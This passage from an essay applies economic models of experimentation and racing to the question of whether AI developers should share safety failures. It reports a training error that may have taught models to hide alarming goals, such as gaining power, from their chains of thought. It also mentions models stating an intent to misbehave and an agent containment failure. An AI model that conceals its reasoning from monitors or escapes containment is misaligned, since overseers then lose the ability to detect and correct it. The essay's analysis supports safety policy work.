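| Planner who ignores incidents | 7 | 30% | 21% |
| Private results, with reports after four trials each | 8 | 34% | 17% |
| No contact | 10 | 40% | 33% for each party |

If each incident does harm worth 20, each trial does expected harm worth 1, as in the earlier example of a bad drug. Five public trials are therefore again one too many, and Heidhues and colleagues' plan of reporting late, which solved the free-riding problem, adds three more trials.

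If an incident costs outsiders between about 11 and 18, the planner wants five trials. Free-riding happens to produce exactly that number, which benefits the public.

The opposite can be true of research on safety methods. A laboratory test of a new way to detect deception in a model may endanger nobody, while a method that worked could protect many people. Outsiders would then want more trials than the developers' planner would order, and abandoning a good method early would be a serious loss. So the public value of extra trials depends on whether the danger comes from running the trial or from not having the method.

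### Catastrophes that leave no failure to report

A trial that causes an irreversible catastrophe can't serve as a warning for the next developer. In the worst case, nobody is left to report it or learn from it. Developers can share only near misses and other warnings from earlier trials.

Suppose each trial of a dangerous method has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 20% chance of a near miss that reveals the danger. If developers report every near miss and all stop at the first one, the chance that a catastrophe comes first is 1 in 21, or about 5%. If five developers instead withhold their near misses and each continues until it has its own, the chance of a catastrophe rises to about 22%. This assumes that developers recognise a near miss and then stop, neither of which is guaranteed.

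Some mistakes can also remove evidence of misbehaviour before anyone reads it. Redwood Research tentatively estimates a 3% chance that OpenAI's error taught its models to stop mentioning alarming things in their chains of thought, such as a goal of gaining power. If so, later models could learn to do the same, because OpenAI sometimes trains them on text that earlier models wrote.

### Which models fit AI development

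Akcigit and Liu's model of rivalry best fits a developer that has found a technical dead end and wants its competitors to keep wasting engineers' time and computing power on it. The developer has this motive only if it and its competitors want the same next project. The motive also weakens if a rival's failure could hurt the whole industry, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where one firm's disaster ends the other's profits too. Developers are therefore probably most tempted to stay silent about failures that would cost a rival money without causing a public accident, and these aren't the failures that outsiders most need them to share.

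Renault and colleagues' model fits better when developers can see what their rivals release but not their internal test results. If a competitor keeps using a method, others may infer that it works. Redwood Research made a similar inference when it criticised Anthropic's errors. It applauded OpenAI for apparently keeping chains of thought out of training, partly because OpenAI's models seemed so willing to admit in them that they intended to misbehave. OpenAI later found in its own scan that it had made the same mistake as Anthropic.

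In that model, the parties can over-experiment only up to a limit, at least when neither randomises, but this limit doesn't apply to AI safety. The limit depends on a single success proving that an option is good, and a year without an incident doesn't prove that a method is safe. The parties in the model also aren't rivals.

Bonatti and Hörner's models, in which parties hide how much they have tried, fit cases where outsiders can't tell how much testing or training went into a result. OpenAI said that the error affected 1.5% of training attempts for one model, but it didn't say how many attempts there were because the scale of its training is commercially sensitive. Redwood Research calls this number the most important fact missing from OpenAI's account. Even a small share of a very large training run could involve more training than almost any published experiment on how models learn to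 hide their reasoning.

### Objections to sharing safety findings

Safety findings can also spread through research papers and through staff who move between companies. Papers did spread the general warning about chains of thought, but both companies still made the error. Redwood Research speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel, that any group could make the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. A new employee who had seen the mistake elsewhere could help only if she joined the right group in time. A report describing where the error occurred and how to test for it would be more useful than a general warning or a new employee's experience.

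Another objection is that rivals may not believe a competitor's warning. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected companies because of the model's hacking abilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" but accepted that some safety concerns were legitimate, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*.

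A month later, OpenAI limited a comparable model to vetted cyber defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). OpenAI may have reached the same conclusion on its own rather than in response to the warning, since Axios' *Scoop* (2026) says it had begun a restricted-access programme in February.

Outside reviewers can make a warning more credible. OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its account of the chain-of-thought error and added answers to the reviewers' most important questions. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that the error had probably done little damage, but said the published evidence would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI was reporting selectively. A suspicious rival might make that assumption.

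A permanent body could do this more regularly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes plans for one modelled on the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body would make warnings more credible only if it could examine the evidence behind them.

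Disclosure can also help a competitor build a more capable model, or help a criminal misuse one. Anthropic gave both reasons for redacting parts of its risk report. It said it would show the full text to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

How much a redaction matters depends on what the reader needs to do. A rival could check its own training for the chain-of-thought error without knowing how large OpenAI's training run was, though outsiders would need that number to fully judge how much harm the error had done. Developers can often help others avoid a mistake while keeping their most valuable secrets. This is harder when the finding is a dangerous capability, such as a new way to break into computers.

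### Could more information make a race more dangerous?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that AI developers may take greater risks when they know more about each other. In their model, each team has a random capability between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its care. The team with the highest score wins, and then causes a disaster with probability one minus its level of care. A team's enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much it minds a rival's success, where 1 means it minds this as much as a disaster.

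With two teams, an enmity of 1 and $\mu = 2$, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each also knows the other's, because a leader that discovers a rival close behind takes less care to stay ahead. But if enmity and $\mu$ are both 0.5, the risk falls from 78% to 67% when teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own.

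Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to a similar race between two states. They find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead is likely to decide the race. In one example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, public knowledge becomes more dangerous once a lead of 0.1 gives more than a 65% chance of winning. Below that threshold, public knowledge is safer because states that learn they are far apart compete less.

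Their model also suggests that rivals who each run dangerous trials will take less care. If both states' trials contribute equally to the risk, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, each takes up to 45% less care than it would if only the winner's trial affected the risk. This is because a state's own care protects it less when some of the risk comes from the other state's trial.

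Both papers compare what rivals know about capabilities, not about failures. A developer that reports an error in its training doesn't tell its competitors how close they are to overtaking it. But some safety findings reveal capabilities. The Hugging Face break-in showed rivals that OpenAI's agents could discover and exploit an unknown software flaw. A developer worried about revealing capabilities could describe how its containment failed and leave out how capable the model was, as far as the two can be separated.

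Bobtcheff and colleagues' model is more relevant because it concerns failures directly. In it, players who learn of each other's failures launch sooner, but the average number of bad launches stays the same. That is a reason to combine the sharing of findings with a fixed standard of evidence for release, so that developers can't use what they learn to rush.

Faster information about whether a rival has stopped can also either help or hinder stopping. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that suspect their rival might never stop can coordinate on stopping immediately if they trust each other enough. If they learn of each other's decisions slightly faster, this coordination may break down, because each firm would rather wait to see the other stop first. If they learn much faster, stopping immediately becomes an equilibrium again.
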